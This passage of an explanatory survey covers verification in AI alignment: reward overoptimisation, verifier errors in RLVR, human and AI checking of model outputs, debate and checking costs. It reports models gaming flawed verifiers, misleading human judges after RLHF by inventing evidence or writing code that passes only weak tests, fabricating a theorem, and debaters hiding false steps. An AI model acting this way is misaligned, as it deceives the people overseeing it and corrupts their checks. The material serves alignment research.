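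With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance.

More comparisons help only slowly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that in a simplified model the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K, which is d², is how far training may move the policy. Raising K beyond about log M brings no further true improvement and risks a decline. Ignoring constants, doubling the safe K requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a reward model again stood in for people.

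### Reward hacking in 2026

An AI system is *reward hacking* when it raises its reward in ways that don't serve the intended task. This is hard to measure because tasks with an imperfect verifier usually have no exact one to compare it with. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built tasks on which a program could compute the true score exactly. They then degraded the verifier in seven realistic ways and trained models against each version. Under one lenient version, the model learned to pad its work. The reward showed no fall, ending at 0.94 out of 1, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were only 96 test episodes.

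Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why training can raise the reward while making fewer answers right. In RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning, a program called the verifier checks the answers. The average reward is p, the share of answers the verifier accepts. If it accepts every right answer, and a share q of the answers it accepts is wrong, then the share of all answers that are right is p(1 − q). Suppose a model starts with p = 40% and q = 25%, so that 30% of its answers are right. If training raises p to 80% and q to 70%, the reward doubles, but the share of right answers falls to 24%.

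Training doesn't discourage errors that pass the check, because they earn the same reward as right answers. It can even reinforce them, because the model learns from its own attempts, and as these errors become more common, they contribute more to each update.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal the problem. Everything in it, including the answers, verdicts and updates, would be the same if all the accepted answers were right. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise as many false alarms in a clean run as true ones in a hacked run. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about which answers are right. A person who reads a few of the answers does have other information, and Moya and colleagues show that independent checks on some accepted answers can supply what the record lacks. In their experiment with a language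 model, corrections based on such checks reversed a decline in correctness.

Reddy and Karmakar found a similar result for code. When they trained a model against a fixed reward model, the learned score rose while the share of programs that worked fell by 90%. They then repeated the training, but this time they ran 10% of the programs and used the results to keep updating the reward model. The final success rate was six times as high as with the fixed reward model. Like the Atari comparisons, these checks covered the model's current answers, so the reward model could learn from its newest mistakes.

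### Ordinary and optimised candidates

An error rate measured before training is a poor predictor of how much harm the errors will do. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger them.

A model can't learn to exploit random errors. If a verifier randomly rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favours right answers, though less strongly. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

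A model can, however, learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. In another study, researchers planted a flaw that made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain word. After training, the model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 86% without the flaw. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because doing so brought too little reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that hacking increased when the verifier accepted the same kind of error on more questions, and that this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model.

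A verifier can judge nearly all ordinary candidate solutions correctly and still fail on those that training or search has optimised to pass it. Wentworth made a similar point about adversaries, but this failure can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Reddy and Karmakar therefore require a good verifier to be accurate, use few resources and stay robust under optimisation.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but it confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and someone may have written that statement incorrectly. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

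Most published error rates for verifiers come from a fixed set of answers. Those rates can change when a stronger model writes the answers, as Zhou and colleagues found, and they don't show what errors a deliberate search would find. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a program searched for wrong fixes that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18% of the sampled tasks on its first try, and for 28% when it could keep revising. Developers who want to know whether a verifier is safe to train against therefore have to test it on answers optimised to pass it, and test it again whenever the model writing the answers improves.

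## Can people check work they could not have produced?

Developers who test a verifier need someone to judge which answers are good, and for most tasks that means a person. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a much more ambitious use of human judgment. He suggested building an AI that does alignment research so that people could concentrate on evaluating its work, even if they might never have come up with it themselves.

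### Games, products and jobs

Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks besides the problems in NP. Football fans can see who is winning, though few of them could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend much less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and a company that couldn't judge it would promote and fire people more or less at random.

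Sports are a biased sample, for a reason Leike gives. A game attracts spectators only if they can follow it and if playing it well is hard, so the games people watch will be easier to judge than to play well. Leike also names products that buyers can't judge, such as nutritional supplements. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, and many on the market don't contain what their labels list.

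Leike gives other exceptions too. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that some encrypted data contains one. Two of his exceptions bear directly on AI research. The first is a deliberately hidden flaw. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. The second is code that is too dangerous to run before anyone has reviewed it. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

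### How much do reviewers agree?

Leike's most specific evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet two committees judging the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them and 94% of the time on which ones deserved a talk or other special attention, which Leike calls "an incredibly high agreement rate".

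Much of that agreement would have happened by chance. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the 882 papers. Two committees accepting papers at random at this rate would agree on 65% of them, with both accepting 5% and both rejecting 60%. The real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from 65% to 100% (Scott's π = 0.34).

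The 94% figure is even weaker. One committee picked 29 papers for special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Nearly all the agreement was on papers that neither committee picked. The actual agreement was 94.6%, and picking the same number of papers at random would have produced 94.1%.

Leike also compares the committees with people who rate language models' responses for OpenAI, who agree 70% to 80% of the time. If those raters choose between two responses, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. By that measure, the raters agree more than the committees do.

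The reviews still contain some information. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected. Many of the disputed papers were borderline. In a follow-up survey, 48% of responses were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a later paper on the experiment, estimates that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again.

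Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, so the experiment supports only a modest version of Leike's claim, that 12 hours of reviewing reveals something about 1,000 hours of work.

### Handing alignment research to AI

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth argues that buyers overlook most faults in what they buy, so manufacturers gain nothing by fixing them. He sees this in the goods in his house and expects the same of alignment research done by AIs. Part of the problem is a missing criterion, as in the refrigerator example, but a research paper may also not contain enough information for a reader to check its claims. If Wentworth read a paper about what controls inflammation during skull surgery, he could look for signs of manipulated statistics, but he couldn't tell from the paper alone whether its main result was true.

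He thinks some vital properties are hard to check, and that any one of them could block delegation. These include whether an AI is strategically deceiving people, whether it is building another AI, and whether its idea of "human" still matches ours in unfamiliar situations.

One commenter replied that checking only has to be easier than doing the work oneself, and doubted that delegation depends much on checking at all. The commenter considered a case where AI systems twice as capable as people have to help align even more capable systems. If the first systems are trustworthy, their help improves the odds of success, and if they aren't, research by people alone was unlikely to succeed anyway.

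The commenter and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. The commenter compares delegation with another way of getting the work done, and delegation can easily be the better of the two. Wentworth asks whether the result will be good enough to stake lives on, and the better option can still fail that test. He also thinks people can't check whether the first systems are trustworthy.

Another commenter thought that people could learn from the deception they do catch. If a training method keeps producing AI systems that tell clumsy lies, developers can stop using it before it produces one that lies subtly. Someone else replied that the evidence might look good until disaster strikes, just as FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, looked like an excellent investment until it collapsed.

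Leike distinguished a strong claim from a weak one in an online discussion in 2022. The strong claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals matters much less, because an AI can always write more. Leike thought the strong claim was probably false, but said that if it were true, ordinary training on human judgments would be enough to build an AI that does useful alignment research. He was optimistic about the weak claim, which is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

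A participant in that discussion used a counting argument to show why the strong claim matters. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would convince an expert reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. An AI that picked a convincing text at random would then have a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Giving the reviewer more time would reduce the number of convincing texts, but perhaps not by enough. Another participant objected that the same reasoning applies to human authors, yet it would be an exaggeration to say that almost everything convincing they write is wrong. Human authors, however, usually try to find the truth first and can see how they reached their conclusions, rather than choosing at random among convincing texts. The argument therefore applies most strongly to an AI that has learned to seek approval.

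Leike had also argued that if alignment research weren't easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could never convince anyone else. Others pointed out in reply that readers rely partly on a human author's honesty, and that people may be too easy to convince. Checking also looks easy partly because people have already done the work of learning how to check. One participant gave the example of the cipher AES. Cryptographers had spent decades learning which attacks a cipher must resist, and designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort.

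### People judging AI's work

Training on human approval can make mistakes harder for people to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgments.) One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two possible answers was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. They could run the program to check.

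After the models were trained, people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading test, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

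The reading model had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. The programming model had learned to write code that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Its reward came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. This is overoptimisation again, but here the flawed answers fooled people as well as getting high reward. The effect might be smaller with judges who take more time, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit.

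Giving people something shorter to check doesn't necessarily help. An *assertion* is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers have suggested that programmers could review AI-written assertions instead of the program itself. In one example, an AI wrote an assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The assertion compared only numbers with different values. For a list containing 2 twice, the function would correctly answer yes, but the assertion would raise an error.

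In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions written by older language models. They judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones accurately, and felt about equally sure in both cases. At these rates, if half of all assertions were wrong, about 41% of those the programmers approved would be wrong. Explanations in plain English made no difference overall, but poor explanations led to worse judgments than good ones and left programmers more confident than no explanation did.

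In everyday work, many people check even less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected accounts from about 500 scientists of how they check AI-written code. About 53% ran it, 19% read it, and fewer than 3% mentioned a set of tests. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but a program that averages the wrong column of a table can run without crashing.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of people who review software changes for others. About half said they examine AI-written changes more strictly than human-written ones. They also lose some of the benefit of asking the author. When the logic is complicated, 71% ask a human author to explain it, but only 50% ask for clarification when an AI wrote the change. The person who instructed the AI may not understand the code either.

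Experts with enough time do much better. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems in mathematics whose solutions were unpublished. One had taken two mathematicians four or five months to solve. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the 39 resulting proofs within days, with two or three referees for each proof. For seven of the problems, at least one proof needed no more than minor corrections.

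The referees also caught errors that would have fooled a casual reader. They constructed a counterexample to a key step in one proof. Another proof relied on a theorem attributed to an earlier paper, but the referees noticed that the paper contained no such theorem. The AI had made up the theorem, which was essentially the result it was supposed to prove. The AI proofs tended to give great detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones, which an expert checks first.

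This is good evidence that specialists can check proofs much faster than people can find them. But the referees worked in the same fields as the problems, and some compared the AI proofs with the human solution. Nobody knows how many errors they missed. Judging the reasoning is also harder than judging the result. In a grader reliability test in *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders agreed 94% of the time on whether an AI's final answer was right, but only 67% of the time on whether its logic was faulty.

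### AI critics

If, as Christiano argued, flaws are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, people can have an AI look for them. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2022 by training a language model to criticise summaries of texts. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Leike, who worked on the study, was surprised that the effect was so strong, because the task wasn't hard for people and the model wasn't better at it than they were. He suggested that one explanation might be that the people hadn't been very careful.

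Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to generate answers, to discriminate between good and bad ones, and to write critiques that help a person see what is wrong with an answer. Users benefit directly only from the critiques. If a model discriminates well but writes poor critiques, some of its information about flaws never reaches them. The researchers found such a gap. Leike described it as small but worried that it didn't shrink as models grew larger.

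Today's AI models can find mistakes that careful experts have overlooked. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in those from 11 papers. For another 7 papers, the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. The mathematicians confirmed and fixed the problems. Nobody has found any more since, though some may remain. The mathematicians had missed errors in their translations of more than a fifth of the papers, but they could recognise those errors once an AI had pointed them out.

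A critic helps only if people check what it reports. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published research papers. Several were impressed that the AI had found apparent errors in the papers' code, which a human reviewer would probably never have opened. But one of them checked such a claim by asking another AI, which said it was true, instead of reading the code. Since models often make the same errors, this is weaker evidence than a person's own check would have been.

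### Recursive reward modelling and debate

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends this kind of help step by step. People first train AI systems on tasks they can evaluate alone. Those systems then help people evaluate harder tasks, and systems trained on those tasks help with harder ones still. Someone who wants an AI to write a novel might first train one helper to summarise plots and another to find contradictions, then use their reports to judge the novel.

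The method works only while evaluating work with help remains easier than producing it. Leike doesn't expect that to last indefinitely, but he thinks it only has to last long enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which one has won. The idea comes from complexity theory. A problem in NP asks whether there is an x for which φ(x) holds, and one AI can prove that the answer is yes by supplying x. Many other claims have the form "there is an x such that for every y, φ(x, y) holds". One example is the claim that some plan x is at least as good as every other plan y. Supplying x doesn't prove this, because the judge would still have to consider every y.

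An opposing AI can search for a better plan on the judge's behalf. In the ten-hour problem, suppose one AI proposes activity A, worth 30, and says no plan is better. The other AI answers with B and C, worth 48 together, and the judge only has to compare two numbers. If the first AI had proposed B and C, its opponent could not have offered anything better.

Debates can have more turns. To test a chess plan, two AIs can play it out, with one following the plan and the other picking the replies most likely to defeat it. The judge then follows a single line of play instead of every possible one. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with only polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

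Debate has helped people in practice, at least on a small scale. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. They answered correctly 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after two language models that could read the story debated the answer.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, apply a similar idea to mathematics that may be too hard for people to judge as a whole. An answer passes if no rival model can point to an error that stands up to examination, so a passing answer may still contain errors that these critics missed. Other models judge each alleged error first. If they disagree, a person answers a narrow question, such as whether a counterexample refutes one step. A rival can also object that a step is too obscure to check, so an answer can't pass just by being incomprehensible.

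Perfect play is a strong assumption. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument so long that even the opponent can't find the false step. Suppose the debater claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. The debater divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. The opponent can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but has to guess which range contains a factor. The debater then divides the chosen range in two, and the opponent guesses again. After about 3,300 rounds, the range has shrunk to a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

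Leike replies that people can learn how a quick test for primes works and accept its result as evidence. If an AI can't support a claim with evidence people understand, they can reject any work that depends on that claim. This is safe but may lose or delay the benefits of correct work. For example, an AI might correctly predict that a new drug is harmless without being able to explain why, and people would have to do without the drug or run long trials.

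Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) changed the rules of debate instead. In *prover-estimator debate*, a prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how probable each one is. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. This lets the estimator express doubt without knowing where the error is. If an argument has 100 steps and probably contains one mistake, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it will struggle to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

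They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as a dishonest one, provided that the argument is *stable*, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number isn't stable. With about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible factors, one real factor hardly changes the probability for any particular candidate, but it decides whether the number is prime. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter in alignment research are stable.

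### The cost of human checking

All these methods use some human time, which isn't getting cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe the spread of AI in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on how fast people can read, think and learn from experience.

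Suppose a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check. If an AI does the writing, people who used to spend 11 hours on each report can now check 11 in the same time. A faster AI can't raise that number. If it writes 100 reports in those 11 hours, people have to leave 89 unchecked or check all 100 in less than seven minutes each.

Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may profit from releasing such work unchecked if other people bear most of the harm. They warn that having one AI check another creates false confidence when both miss the same errors. They also use their model to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first big uses of AI, since people can check these in seconds. The model is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how fast the costs of automating and checking are diverging.

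Scientific publishing shows signs of the same problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that the effort of writing a paper used to keep out much careless work. AI has removed most of that effort, but every reader who wants to check a paper still has to reconstruct its argument. Ma proposes that authors also publish a map of their claims and the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The author would spend some time making the map once, and every reader would save time by being able to check one link in the argument without working through the whole paper.

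The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked quickly, although nobody could have read its 17 million lines in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they certified it. Experts had already examined the short formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's log of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

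The computers did nearly all of this work, because people had already agreed on an exact statement of what they wanted. For most other tasks, an expert would have to write that statement first or judge the result directly. Catalini and colleagues doubt there will be enough experts. They acquire much of their judgment by doing routine work early in their careers, and companies are now giving that work to AI.
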